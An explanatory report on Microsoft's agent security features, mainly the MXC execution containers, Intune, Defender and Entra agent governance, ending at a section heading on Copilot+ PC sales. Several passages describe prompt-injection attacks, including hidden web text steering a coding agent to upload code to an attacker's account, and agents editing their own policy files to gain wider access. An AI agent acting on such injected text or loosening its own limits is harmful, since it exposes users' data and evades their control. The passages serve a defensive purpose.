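Recall's filters keep a website out of the snapshots but don't stop the site, the internet provider or an employer from tracking the visit, according to Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience*.

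An agent also creates records on the PC, including its conversations, its search index and a log of its actions. Microsoft wants a tamper-evident log, which would help a user work out what went wrong. But a log that lists every file an agent opened can itself reveal a medical condition or a planned resignation, so it needs the same protection as the files.

Once data reaches the cloud, the user has to rely on Microsoft's terms. Before the September 2026 overhaul, Microsoft stored prompts and answers from the business version of Copilot but promised not to train its foundation models on them. The consumer version also saved conversations, which Microsoft used for training in many countries unless the user opted out. It is unclear how long Microsoft will keep the contents of local files that the new Copilot sends to the cloud, which for a file such as a tax return matters more than whether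 a local model read it first.

European data-protection law applies to a company's use of personal data on a laptop as well as in a data centre. The company needs a legal basis, must limit the data to what the purpose requires, and may not keep it longer than necessary. Giving an agent standing access to six folders when it needs only one file is hard to reconcile with the limit on data. Accidental disclosure also counts as a data breach, so a company can't avoid responsibility by showing that no attacker was involved. A private person sorting family files is mostly exempt from the law.

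Regulators have taken an interest in local AI before. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office contacted Microsoft about Recall's safeguards within days of the 2024 announcement, even though its snapshots were to stay on the PC.

### Where Microsoft and its critics disagree

Privacy Guides' *Windows Announces “Experimental Agentic Features,” Admits Potential for Prompt Injection and Malware* (2025) praises Microsoft's security work but argues that a PC with agentic features will always be less secure than one without them. Microsoft answers that the features are optional and that users can decide whether the benefit is worth the risk. That works for someone with their own laptop, but less well on a shared PC, where one administrator decides for everyone, or for people whose messages and documents are on someone else's machine.

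The French report *Microsoft insiste avec Copilot* says system administrators reacted angrily to the October plan. Its headline says Copilot will intervene "freely" in the file system. *Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence* says instead that Copilot will act only with the user's permission. This only partly addresses an administrator's concerns, because an employee can let Copilot read files that belong to the employer or its customers. Microsoft also promises tools that let the organisation set the limits.

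Security researchers argue that training models to resist attacks will not be enough. Dziemian and colleagues found one style of attack that, with only small changes, worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. They call for systems that restrict what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from controlling its actions. Microsoft largely agrees. It writes in its post on *Microsoft Execution Containers* (MXC) that "an agent cannot be its own security authority", and MXC is meant to enforce limits that the model can't change.

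The permissions an agent needs for a task can still be used to cause harm. If the homeowner wants the agent to compare the quotes and email the builders, a container that allows both will also allow the leak.

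## How Microsoft Execution Containers limit an agent

Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) control which files, network destinations and parts of the screen an agent can use. A container doesn't make a model any better at recognising hidden instructions, but it limits what the agent can do after following one. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) separates how likely an agent is to fail from how much damage a failure could do. Multiplying the two gives the risk:

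expected damage = chance of a failure × damage per failure

Better training makes an attack on an agent less likely to succeed, and a container reduces the damage if one does. The indirect attacks that worked on GPT-6 Sol in OpenAI's test would probably succeed just as often inside a container, but an agent confined to one coding project couldn't hand over the user's bank statements.

### From a policy to a refusal

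MXC is a software development kit, a set of components that developers build into their own programs. It is open source, so anyone can inspect or reuse the code. Spcnet.it's *Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC)* (2026) lists versions for three common programming systems, Rust, .NET and Node.js. A program that uses the kit runs an agent's command in five steps:

1. The developer writes a policy in JSON, a text format for structured data. The policy lists the folders the command may read or change, the network destinations it may reach, and whether it may use the clipboard and the display.
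2. The program passes the policy to the kit, together with the command and the type of container.
3. The kit checks the request and translates the policy into the operating system's own controls.
4. The operating system runs the command inside the container. Any other programs that the command starts are subject to the same limits.
5. If one of them tries something the policy doesn't permit, the operating system refuses and returns an error.

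On Windows, the default container builds on AppContainer, which Windows has long used to confine apps from the Microsoft Store. Windows normally gives a program the same access to files as the person who started it, but a program in an AppContainer has a separate identity with far fewer rights. When the program tries to open a file, the kernel (the core of the operating system) checks whether the file's permissions include that identity and denies access if they don't. The program can't skip this check because only the kernel can open the file.

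The rules have to be outside the agent's reach because a model may ignore them. Microsoft engineers assume that an agent "will eventually do the wrong thing", either because an attacker misleads it or it makes a mistake. They argue that a prompt can't guarantee what an agent will do, and that a control the agent can reach is "just one tool call away from being bypassed". For example, an agent that can edit its own settings file can remove a restriction.

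The program that starts an MXC container supplies the policy, and the operating system applies it from outside. Code in the container can't change the rules while it runs. But the developer should keep the policy file out of any folder the agent can write to. Otherwise the agent could edit the file and get wider access the next time the program starts a container.

The protection also depends on what the developer puts in the container. According to *Microsoft Execution Containers*, this can be a piece of generated code, a plug-in, a tool, the harness or the entire agent. If the container holds only the commands the agent runs, the harness keeps the user's normal access, and MXC doesn't restrict any file-reading functions built into it. Putting the whole agent in the container restricts those functions too, but an agent that uses a cloud model then needs permission to connect to the model's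 provider, and an attacker may be able to use that connection to get data out.

### What the agent learns from a refusal

A refusal reaches the agent as an ordinary error. The kit returns the command's output, its error messages and an exit code, which is zero if the command succeeded. The harness normally passes this information to the model, which decides what to do next.

On Windows, a program that tries to open a forbidden file usually gets an "access denied" error. The default container on Linux hides forbidden folders instead, so the program may get a "file not found" error. A model that sees this error could waste time looking for the file or trying to recreate it.

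An exit code also doesn't show whether the policy blocked a command or the command had a bug. A model that hasn't been given the policy may try to reach a blocked file in several other ways. MXC should refuse every attempt, but the attempts still waste the user's tokens or time. A well-designed harness would give the model its limits at the start and let it request more access from the user when needed.

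The program that starts the container also has to handle failures. CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026) advises developers to expect refusals and timeouts, and to stop if the PC can't provide the isolation they need. If the program instead ran the command without a container, the user would not have the protection they expected.

### A coding agent with one folder and one server

Suppose an agent maintains the website of an online shop. Its code is in a folder called C:\work\shop. The agent also downloads packages, which are ready-made pieces of code, from registry.npmjs.org, the main server for JavaScript packages. The developer's request might begin like this (JSON requires the double backslashes):

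```json
{
  "command": "npm install",
  "filesystem": {
    "readonlyPaths": ["C:\\Program Files\\nodejs"],
    "readwritePaths": ["C:\\work\\shop"]
  },
  "network": {
    "egress": { "default": "deny" }
  },
  "timeoutMs": 30000
}
```

The layout follows CodeReport Global's sample for version 1.0, and the field name for writable folders comes from Microsoft's June documentation. The command installs the packages the website needs. It can read the Node.js program's folder, which it needs in order to run, and can change files only in the project folder. The time limit is 30 seconds, which may be too short for a large installation.

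"Egress" means outgoing connections, and this request blocks all of them. The developer then has to add the package server as the only permitted destination. With that exception in place, four actions would turn out as follows:

| Action | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Change the shopping-basket code in the project folder | Succeeds | The policy makes the folder writable |
| Download a package from registry.npmjs.org | Succeeds | The policy permits this server |
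| Read a bank statement in the Documents folder | Fails | The policy doesn't include the folder |
| Upload the project to another website | Fails | The default rule blocks every other destination |

The agent can't read the bank statement even though the person who started the agent can. The upload fails whether an attacker tricked the model or the model chose the wrong website by itself.

The limits also apply to code that neither the developer nor the model wrote. A JavaScript package can run a script during installation, and attackers have often used such scripts to steal passwords. In this example the script would run in the same container as the installation command, so a malicious package couldn't read the Documents folder either.

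The June preview could not enforce all of this on Windows by itself. Microsoft listed blocking outgoing connections and filtering by server name as "not yet supported on Windows", although the preview did support a proxy, an intermediary that can filter traffic. The preview also lacked denied paths on Windows, which developers need to exclude one item from a permitted folder, such as a file of passwords kept with a project's code.

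Spcnet.it lists permitted destinations and denied paths among the features of the October release. But CodeReport Global warns that support for rules varies by container type, and recommends checking which rules take effect on the operating system in use. Trying the four actions in the table would be a good first check.

### Finding the right permissions

Developers often don't know in advance which files a program needs. A build tool may read settings from a dozen places and store temporary files in others. If the policy leaves out one of these places, the agent's work fails for no obvious reason, and the easiest fix is to allow access to far more than necessary.

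MXC has an audit mode that records every resource a command tries to use, so the developer can base a policy on those records. But audit mode turns off the protection while it records. CodeReport Global and Spcnet.it warn against using it with code the developer doesn't trust.

Audit mode records the files and folders an agent uses, but a model can generate different commands every time, so a recording of ten tasks may miss a folder that the eleventh needs. The recording may also include files that the agent opened unnecessarily, and a developer who copied the whole list into the policy would make that access permanent. It is safer to remove whatever the task doesn't require first. A separate debug mode gives detailed output on what happens in a container, which helps developers find out why a command failed.

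### Types of container

The default process container is lightweight, but it shares the Windows kernel with the rest of the PC, so code inside can escape by exploiting a flaw in the kernel. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. Code that takes over that kernel still has to break out of the virtual machine to reach Windows, which is usually much harder.

Containers with stronger isolation generally take longer to start, and an agent may run hundreds of commands. In a hypothetical task with 200 commands that each start a new container, a startup delay of 0.05 seconds would add 10 seconds to the task, and a delay of 5 seconds would add almost 17 minutes. This difference explains why Microsoft offers several types of container.

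The table's strength and speed ratings are based on how each technology generally works, not on measurements of MXC. WSL, the Windows Subsystem for Linux, runs Linux programs on a Windows PC.

| Type | What separates the agent from the user's PC | Strength | Speed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process container | Permission checks by the shared Windows kernel | Basic | Fastest | Generally available |
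| Isolated session | A separate Windows session, with the same kernel | Better for agents that use the screen | Fairly fast | In version 1.0, with no experimental label |
| Windows Sandbox | A temporary virtual machine running Windows | High | Slow to start | In version 1.0, with no experimental label |
| Small virtual machine (micro-VM) | A virtual machine with a minimal system | High | Fast for a virtual machine | Experimental |
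| Linux container | A container in the virtual machine that WSL uses | High | Moderate | In version 1.0, with no experimental label |
| Cloud PC (Windows 365 for Agents) | A separate computer in a data centre | Highest for files on the PC | Depends on the network | Service available, MXC support promised in June |

The statuses of the local types come from CodeReport Global and Spcnet.it. WSL's own containers became generally available shortly before MXC did, according to Linuxiac's *Microsoft Brings Native Linux Container Workflows to WSL* (2026).

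An isolated session is useful for an agent that clicks and types. In the user's own session, such an agent might see a private message on the screen or read a password from the clipboard. A separate session has its own desktop, so the agent can operate programs without seeing the user's windows. The separation doesn't protect against a flaw in the kernel, which both sessions share.

Micro-VMs have a separate kernel but start quickly because they leave out most of an ordinary operating system. Many Windows programs need the missing parts, which limits compatibility. Micro-VMs would suit short pieces of code that a model has just written and nobody has checked. Strong isolation matters most for this kind of code, so the experimental status of micro-VMs is a gap in version 1.0.

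A cloud PC protects local files best because the agent runs on a different machine. But it is a poor fit for sorting files on a laptop, because the user would first have to copy them to the cloud.

MXC's default on Windows is a process container, which is fast partly because it doesn't start a virtual machine. In June, SC Media's *Microsoft introduces execution containers for AI agents* described MXC as a layer with near-native start-up times that relies on a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, which is misleading as a description of the whole product.

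A developer can avoid repeated delays by keeping one container for several commands. MXC supports this with separate steps for preparing, starting, using, stopping and removing a container. Reuse is less secure, because a malicious file left behind by one task can affect the next. It makes sense to reuse a container within a project and to create a new one for a different customer's code.

### macOS and Linux

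Developers can use the same kit on all three desktop operating systems, but the protection comes from different technology on each. On macOS, MXC uses only Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandbox (a restricted environment for running programs). The macOS kernel checks a program's actions against a list of rules and blocks any that break them.

The default on Linux is Bubblewrap, which builds a private view of the computer for each program. If the policy permits two folders, the program can access those two and little else. Developers can also choose LXC, which runs something closer to a complete Linux system but shares the host's kernel. Micro-VMs are available on Linux too, again as an experiment. Bubblewrap and LXC are separate programs that must be installed before MXC can use them.

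A company whose programmers use both Windows and Macs can therefore write much the same policy for everyone, but it has to test the policy on each system. In June, for example, a policy that relied on a proxy worked on Windows but not on macOS. Central management also covers less than the kit does. The Intune policies described in *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access* (Nair, 2026) are part of Microsoft's plan for process containers on Windows 11.

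### From an early preview to version 1.0

Microsoft made its case for MXC at the Build conference in June. Its *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) argues that security has to extend beyond the application and the model into the operating system. In the MXC documentation, Microsoft warned that some of the policies the kit generated were "overly permissive" and that no MXC profile should yet be considered a security boundary.

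Microsoft uses "security boundary" to mean a separation that it aims to maintain against attack, so it normally fixes serious flaws in one with a security update. It doesn't make the same commitment for a feature that only makes an attack harder. In its June warning, Microsoft told developers that they could use MXC to build and test agents but shouldn't rely on it to stop hostile code.

Over the summer, Microsoft removed the experimental label from the macOS version but kept the warning. Version 1.0 followed on 7 October.

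| | Preview in June | Version 1.0 in October |
|---|---|---|
| Programming systems | Node.js | Rust, .NET and Node.js |
| Experimental types | Windows Sandbox, isolated sessions, Linux containers on Windows, micro-VMs, macOS | Micro-VMs |
| Blocked or filtered connections on Windows | Through a proxy only | Listed as a feature |
| Microsoft's position on security | Not a security boundary | Enforces the developer's policy while the agent runs |

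This progress was quick, so much of version 1.0 had less than half a year of public testing. At Build, isolated sessions needed a test version of Windows, and InfoQ's *Windows Platform Security and the Race to Secure AI Agents* (2026) still described micro-VMs and Linux containers as planned.

Microsoft had promised to correct the overly permissive policies before a wider release, so the October launch implies that it thinks it has. *Microsoft Execution Containers* presents MXC as a boundary that developers or organisations define and that works independently of the agent. In its example, a coding agent tries to change a server's configuration, and the container "is designed to prevent the operation" whatever the model or its tools do.

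That statement is much stronger than the one in June, but it describes a design goal. It is unclear whether Microsoft now treats process containers as a security boundary in its formal sense. For a company that wants to run hostile code, the answer matters more than the version number, because it determines what Microsoft will do when somebody finds a way to escape the container.

Microsoft's clearest commitments in October concern compatibility. According to CodeReport Global, Microsoft supports the Windows process container on Windows 11 version 24H2 or later and makes no promise about older versions. A program can check whether a computer supports MXC, but some features may be unavailable even if it does.

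### Which agents use MXC

By late October, Spcnet.it listed five products with MXC support and four more that Microsoft had announced:

| Product | What it is | MXC support |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Coding assistant | Available |
| OpenAI Codex | Coding agent | Available |
| Replit | Service for building software with AI | Available |
| LM Studio | Program for running local models | Available |
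| Unsloth AI | Tools for training and running models | Available |
| Claude Code | Anthropic's coding agent | Announced |
| Box | File storage for businesses | Announced |
| Manus | General-purpose agent | Announced |
| Perplexity | AI search company | Announced |

OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, had adopted MXC earlier. TheWinCentral quotes a 3 June post in which Microsoft said that two of OpenClaw's main components, the node and the gateway, run inside MXC on Windows. Nvidia's OpenShell also supports MXC.

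An agent that supports MXC may use it to confine only the commands it runs, not the whole agent. GitHub Copilot's command-line version uses MXC for its local sandbox, according to *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a page of notes on the project. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a similar arrangement, in which the agent works in the user's session while its tool calls and code can run in containers. People choosing an agent may want to check which parts run in a container and whether the container is on by default.

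Microsoft's general Copilot is on neither list, and Microsoft does not appear to have said that it runs inside MXC. Copilot Actions uses a separate desktop and user account, which resemble an isolated session, but that doesn't show that the two use the same system. The new Copilot may still use MXC, since Microsoft presented both as parts of one plan. For now, the tax example depends on the permissions Microsoft builds into Copilot, and MXC may not protect it.

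### What a container can't prevent

A container checks whether the agent may use a folder or server, but not what the agent uses it for. In the shop example, the package server accepts uploads as well as downloads. An attacker could use hidden text in a web page or a package's instructions to give the agent a password for the attacker's account on that server and tell it to publish the shop's code there. The container lets the agent read the code and connect to the server, so the upload could succeed. A rule that lists only the server's name would not stop the upload, but a proxy that permits only downloads would.

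The same problem affects Microsoft's example of a coding agent that can read a server's configuration but not change it. Configuration files often contain passwords. Read-only access stops the agent from changing the server, but an attacker could use a leaked password to make changes directly.

An agent can also leave something harmful in a folder it is allowed to change. If it alters the script that starts the shop's website, and the developer later runs that script outside the container, the script has the developer's full access to the PC. An attack can succeed this way even though the container worked as intended. Developers can reduce this risk by reviewing the agent's changes and running the changed code in a container too.

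Broad policies protect very little. A developer who is tired of error messages may permit the whole user folder and every website, which leaves the agent with nearly all the access it would have without MXC. Good default settings could help, because many developers will never change them.

Narrow policies are difficult for a general assistant such as Copilot because it has to search widely. For example, it may have to search all 20,000 documents on a PC to find the 12 needed for a tax return.

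A developer could divide such a task between two containers. In the first, the agent could search all the documents and copy the 12 papers to a new folder, but would have no network access. In the second, it would have access to the network and only that folder. An attack in the second container could still leak the 12 papers, but not the other 19,988 documents. This works best with a local model, since a cloud model has to receive the text of the documents it examines. This advantage is a better security argument for local models than the general claim that data stays on the PC.

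MXC doesn't control what an agent may do with an online account. An agent that has a GitHub password and permission to connect can delete any project that the account has the right to delete. CodeReport Global therefore recommends keeping production passwords out of containers and limiting each account's rights separately. Commenters on Hacker News had also asked how local limits translate into permissions for outside services.

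MXC limits an agent only when the agent or its tools are started through MXC. Other agents on the PC keep whatever access Windows already gives them, even after MXC is installed. Normally the agent's developer sets it up to run through MXC, but a technically skilled user can do this with the kit's command-line program, which accepts the same kind of policy. An agent that expects full access may not work properly that way.

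### Microsoft's response and outside opinion

Microsoft's developer page says that human confirmation can still be used for sensitive actions, so the company doesn't present containment as sufficient by itself. Requiring the developer to confirm every upload would prevent the theft of the shop's code, provided the developer noticed that the destination account was wrong.

User confirmation is a weak main defence, though. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests. This alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may well have deserved approval, but Anthropic also says that users pay less attention to each request as the number grows. A container can help by automatically refusing clearly forbidden actions, so that people judge only a few difficult ones.

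Microsoft engineers also acknowledge that one set of file permissions isn't enough for an agent shared within a company. The agent may take requests from people with different rights, so the system has to establish who is asking, what authority that person has, what the agent's environment can reach, and where the agent's passwords are stored. MXC mainly deals with the agent's environment. The rest depends on identity systems and the services the agent uses.

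There is little independent evidence of MXC's strength. CodeReport Global explains how to use version 1.0 and stresses that general availability is not a security certification. Spcnet.it considers it a practical way to give agents only the access they need, without building a sandbox from scratch. Neither reports an attempt to break out of a container. Microsoft invited security researchers to work with it in June, and the source code is public, so better evidence may follow. Until then, a cautious organisation could use process containers to limit mistakes by agents it broadly trusts, and choose a virtual machine or a separate computer for code that may be hostile.

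### Other sandboxes for agents

MXC has several alternatives, some of which use the same technology. Claude Code's sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and Bubblewrap on Linux, as MXC does by default. For an agent that already has such a sandbox, MXC's main benefit is a supported way to sandbox it on Windows.

Nvidia's OpenShell also starts from a written policy. According to Nvidia's *Policy Schema Reference*, OpenShell locks some rules, including those for files, when it creates a sandbox, but other rules can change while the sandbox is running. This is useful for an agent that works for hours, because its operator can adjust some permissions without restarting the task.

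Docker, whose containers are widely used to package and run software, covers more kinds of access than MXC. *AI Agent Governance*, by Roy and Narang, describes Docker controls for an agent's network connections, files, credentials and Model Context Protocol tools. The controls on credentials and tools address some risks that MXC leaves to other software, such as an agent using a GitHub password to delete a project. Roy and Narang also urge companies to test whether their limits work, which is just as necessary with MXC.

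With MXC, a developer who needs an agent to run on Windows, macOS and Linux can use a single kit that offers several levels of isolation. A team that works only on Linux gains less, because Bubblewrap and Docker were already available there.

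## How organisations identify and manage agents

A container limits what an agent can do, but a company also needs to know which agent did what. Suppose Maria, who works in accounting, asks an agent to tidy a folder of invoices, and the next day 300 of them are missing. If the agent ran under Maria's account, the log shows her name on every deletion, whether she or the agent made it. Disabling that account to stop the agent would also lock Maria out.

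The table shows the name in the log in each case.

| Event | Agent uses Maria's account | Agent has its own account |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes 300 invoices at 14:05 | Maria | Invoice agent |
| Maria deletes one invoice at 14:07 | Maria | Maria |

An agent in Microsoft 365 can use the authority of the person it works for, run as an application or have its own identity, according to *Microsoft Build 2026*, a report from the research firm Futurum (Ashley, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2026). It makes sense for an agent that only sorts one person's inbox to use that person's authority. A separate identity matters more when an agent works unattended or for several people.

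### An account for the agent

Windows runs every program under an account, which it uses to check permissions and label entries in its event log. An agent in an isolated session gets its own account, and Microsoft says Windows attributes all activity in the session to that account. The account can be local, recognised only by that PC, or backed by Entra, Microsoft's service for managing sign-ins and access. With an Entra identity, an organisation can match the agent's activity on the PC with its activity in cloud services.

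Administrators can monitor these accounts with the event log tools they already use, according to Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025). But Windows records access to individual files only if an administrator has turned on auditing for them, so the log may not show everything the agent read. The log also doesn't record why the agent acted, so the entry for the 300 invoices would look the same whether Maria had asked for the deletion, the agent had misunderstood her or a hidden instruction had misled it. To find out, the company would need the agent's record of its requests and tool calls.

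Microsoft promises agents a separate account only in isolated sessions. Process containers, which GitHub Copilot's command-line version uses, run in the developer's own environment. Log entries for an agent in a process container therefore probably still carry the developer's name, even though the container restricts what the agent can reach.

Cloud agents can get an Entra Agent ID, which distinguishes them from people in the company's list of identities. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom agents, creates one for every new agent, and customers can't opt out, according to KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID* (2026). At Ignite on 17 November 2026, Microsoft (2026) extended these IDs to agents from 11 outside platforms, including Amazon, Google, Salesforce, Anthropic and OpenAI. The extension is in preview, and Microsoft expected to finish rolling it out in December.

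### Finding the agents

An administrator has to find out which agents employees are using before deciding what to allow. The main tool is Agent 365, a service Microsoft launched in May 2026 that keeps a register of a company's agents. It combines information from Intune, Entra and Defender, Microsoft's security software. The first agent it searched for on PCs was OpenClaw. Microsoft said customers in Frontier, its early-access programme, could see which devices ran OpenClaw and use Intune to block the common ways of running it.

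Intune can also list the applications on each PC, but this inventory is off by default. An administrator must create a policy to turn it on and assign that policy to the PCs, which must be enrolled in Intune and joined to Entra. The inventory covers ordinary installed Windows programs and apps from the Microsoft Store. A coding agent that a developer installs with a package manager such as npm may not appear.

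Intune specialist Burgerhout (2026) noted in *Microsoft Ignite 2026* that Microsoft's conference summary leaves out how discovery works and what counts as an agent, and would test that first. A company could install the same agent on a spare laptop in three ways, for example as an app, an editor extension and an npm package, and check which ones show up.

### Approving or blocking an agent

If the administrator finds an agent the company doesn't want, Intune's new software compliance policy can help. Microsoft released it as a public preview at Ignite. Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune* (2026) describes the process:

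1. The administrator copies the unwanted program's identifier from the inventory into the policy as restricted software.
2. The administrator assigns the policy to a group of users or PCs.
3. Intune marks any of those PCs with the program installed as non-compliant.
4. Conditional Access, the part of Entra that sets conditions for reaching company resources, blocks the PC if the company requires compliant devices.
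5. The employee uninstalls the program and requests a new check, which can restore access.

This policy cuts the whole PC off from protected company resources, even when the agent is inactive, so the employee may lose access to email, shared files and Teams. The agent can still run and read files already on the laptop.

A careless rule can therefore disrupt many people's work. If 3% of a company's 2,000 PCs have a newly banned app, 60 people could lose access at about the same time. KBY Technologies' *Intune Software Compliance Policy for AI Agents* (2026) recommends starting with an inventory and a small pilot group, and running Conditional Access in report-only mode to see who it would block.

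### Setting limits through Intune

Companies can restrict an approved agent with Intune's agent containment policy, which sets an upper limit on what the agent's containers may allow. In October, Microsoft promised this policy "soon", and Intune was rolling it out by Ignite, according to Microsoft (2026).

The administrator chooses whether agents may read, change or not open each folder, and whether they may use the network. The policy can apply to all known agents that support MXC or to one of them. The agent's developer still decides what each container needs, and Windows compares that request with the company's limit. For example, an administrator might let agents change a project folder but keep them out of a folder of passwords:

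| The agent requests | Windows' response |
|---|---|
| Permission to read the project folder | Grants it |
| Permission to change the project folder | Grants it |
| Permission to read both folders | Denies the request |

When an agent's request is denied, Windows gives the agent enough information to make a smaller one. Millward reports that agents will also be able to explain why they can't finish a task and, where supported, ask the user or administrator to act.

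The policy initially covers process containers for the command-line versions of GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex. It doesn't affect agents that don't use MXC. In June Microsoft said companies would be able to require isolation through Intune, and in November it was still expanding coverage and enforcement.

Other settings date from Microsoft's 2025 previews. Microsoft says administrators can turn off the separate workspaces and application connectors that agents use, or give groups such as developers looser rules than everyone else.

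### Watching agents and stopping them

Defender can monitor some agents while they run. Administrators set its runtime protection to Audit, which records suspicious activity, or Block, which also stops it. According to Burgerhout, Defender has protection specific to Claude Code, Claude Desktop and several forms of GitHub Copilot, and protects OpenClaw, Ollama and the ChatGPT desktop apps through their network traffic.

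Only GitHub Copilot's command-line version appears on both this list and the first list for Intune's containment policy. In November, a company using Claude Code could monitor it with Defender but couldn't yet set its container limits through Intune. A company using Codex's command-line version could set those limits through Intune but couldn't monitor the agent with Defender.

For agents on some connected cloud platforms, Agent 365 shows what someone asked each agent to do, which tools it called and whether it succeeded. At Ignite, Microsoft also released a preview of a continuously updated risk rating for each agent, which administrators can see in Agent 365's admin centre, Defender, Entra and the data-protection service Purview.

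If an agent misbehaves, the company can revoke the access tied to the agent's Entra identity without blocking the employee's account or PC. This works only if the agent uses its own identity. If it has been using the employee's sign-in, the administrator has to block the employee's account or PC as well.

Revoking cloud access also doesn't stop a program on a laptop from changing local files. To prevent that, the company has to remove the program or use a control on the PC itself, such as Defender's Block mode.

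For some jobs, it is easier to keep agents off employees' PCs. With Windows 365 for Agents, an agent takes a cloud PC from a shared pool, does its task and returns the machine, which the service then resets. Marcussen (2026) reports in *Windows 365 for Agents* that a preview announced at Ignite lets these agents use their own identities to reach applications on a company's internal network. He says every organisation he works with has at least one system, such as old business software, that will never have a direct connection for agents.

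### What was available, and which licences it needs

By early December, Defender had the most developed controls, while Intune's agent-specific controls were still in preview. The table combines Microsoft's posts, Burgerhout's account and the licence details in Digital Matters' *Microsoft Ignite 2026 for Small Organizations* (2026).

| Control | Where it acts | Status | Licence or service needed |
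|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery of local agents in Defender | PC | Generally available | Defender for Endpoint Plan 2 |
| Defender runtime protection | PC | Generally available | Defender for Endpoint Plan 2 |
| Agent containment policy | PC | Preview, rolling out | Intune |
| Software compliance policy | Checks the PC, blocks access to company resources | Public preview | Intune and Entra Conditional Access |
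| Basic reports on agent use | Cloud | Generally available | A qualifying Microsoft 365 subscription |
| Premium agent reports | Cloud | Varies by feature | Agent 365 or Microsoft 365 E7 |
| Entra Agent IDs for outside platforms | Cloud | Preview | Agent 365 |
| Windows 365 for Agents | Cloud | Generally available, with internal network access in preview | Windows 365 for Agents |

The basic reports cover Microsoft's ready-made agents and those built on its platforms. They show the number of active users, how long agents run and how often they hit errors, so they won't help a company investigate an unknown program on a laptop. Digital Matters found no price for Agent 365 on the Microsoft pages it read, and Microsoft's Ignite post doesn't list the subscriptions that qualify for basic reports. A small company would need both to work out the cost of managing a few agents.

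Microsoft also introduced tools at Ignite for judging whether agents are worth their cost. Agent 365 Business Analytics forecasts spending and shows which teams use agents, but it was available only through Frontier and required at least one Microsoft 365 Copilot licence.

### Home users and agents outside the system

A home PC normally has no Intune policies and nobody watching Agent 365. Microsoft says consumers who use Defender as their main antivirus program can still get its real-time defences against prompt injection. An agent can also have its own local account on a home PC, but few people will check the event log to find out what it did. In practice, a home user depends on the agent's developer to request narrow permissions, and on Copilot to ask before it does anything serious.

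Small and medium-sized companies can hire a service provider to do this work. Peter Rodenhauser of Corsica Technologies, a Microsoft partner, told Millward that such clients rely heavily on providers to explain what AI tools can do and how to avoid going too far with them. A preview from Ignite lets providers manage agents for several customers from one place.

Even in a well-managed company, the controls don't cover every agent. The compliance preview can't select editor extensions, npm packages or standalone programs, and coding agents often come in these forms. KBY Technologies concludes that the preview suits desktop apps well but command-line tools poorly. Defender may catch some of what Intune misses, but neither can inspect an employee's unmanaged home computer. An agent that runs entirely on a website also installs nothing on the PC.

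Microsoft says organisations have registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365. This shows that the register is widely used, but not what share of agents are in it. Unregistered agents are harder to manage because nobody has checked their permissions or taken responsibility for them.

Writing good rules also takes time. A company with five departments and six approved agents could need 30 different sets of limits, one for each pairing. A single set for everyone would have to allow whatever the most demanding job requires, which would make it too loose for the rest. Burgerhout advises auditing agents before enforcing any limits, because a block might break a tool that developers depend on.

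### Depending on Microsoft's tools

Burgerhout likes the compliance policy because it extends a method that IT staff already use to keep outdated or unencrypted PCs away from company data. This familiarity helps companies that already pay for Intune, Entra and Defender, because they can reuse their device groups, reports and staff training.

The same integration makes Microsoft's controls harder to replace. Runtime protection requires Defender Antivirus in active mode (Nair, 2026, *Securing AI Agents With Runtime Protection Using Microsoft Defender And Intune*). A company that uses another firm's product as its main antivirus would have to switch or go without runtime protection. The Intune controls described here apply only to Windows PCs, so a company with many Macs needs another way to manage agents on them.

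Ashley and colleagues argue that whoever governs a company's agents effectively controls its AI platform, and that Microsoft is claiming this role. Developers can choose their own models and agent software, while Microsoft sells the controls that large customers need. The analysts also see a benefit for customers, who don't have to build separate controls for every agent.

Microsoft has made it easier to connect outside agents to Agent 365. When it announced the service in November 2025, developers needed Microsoft's development kit to build agents that worked fully with it, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025), an independent analyst firm. A year later, companies could connect agents from supported platforms without changing the agents' code. Agent developers therefore depend less on Microsoft, but a company that keeps all its records, identities and rules in Microsoft's services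 depends on it as much as before.

The research firm Gartner named Microsoft a Leader among platforms for managing agents, according to a post on Microsoft's security blog, *Microsoft named a Leader in the 2026 Gartner® Magic Quadrant™* (Abdo and Smith, 2026). The ranking may help a buyer draw up a shortlist, but it doesn't show how many agents these platforms miss on a real company's PCs.

The number of tools is a more everyday concern for IT staff. Microsoft's *Rethinking Windows management for modern IT* (2026) acknowledges that adding another tool "just gives IT one more thing to manage". An administrator may still have to use Agent 365, Intune, Defender and Entra to find an agent, limit it, monitor it and revoke its access.

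## How Copilot+ PCs have sold since 2024

Companies can apply many of these controls to ordinary Windows 11 PCs, but Copilot's local features and the coding model need newer hardware. Microsoft has promoted PCs that run AI locally since 2024. Manufacturers now build tens of millions of them a year, though most buyers seem to have chosen them because they wanted a new PC, not for the AI features.

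### What Microsoft promised buyers

Microsoft introduced the Copilot+ label on 20 May 2024. To qualify, a PC needs an NPU that can perform at least 40 trillion operations a second (40 TOPS), 16 gigabytes of memory and 256 gigabytes of storage. The first models used Qualcomm's Arm chips, and versions with Intel and AMD chips followed.

The memory requirement matters as much as the NPU. A model with 3 billion parameters takes up 1.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, and a 16-gigabyte PC usually has that much free. On an 8-gigabyte PC, Windows and a browser may already need most of the memory.

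Microsoft's *Introducing Copilot+ PCs* (2024) promised all-day battery life and features that no other PC could offer. Its examples were an image generator called Cocreator, captions that translate speech from more than 40 languages, and Recall. Microsoft then delayed Recall over security concerns, so early buyers went without the best-known feature for months.

The term "AI PC" generally covers any computer with an NPU, even one too slow to meet the Copilot+ specification. Some research firms also count Macs.

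### The sales figures

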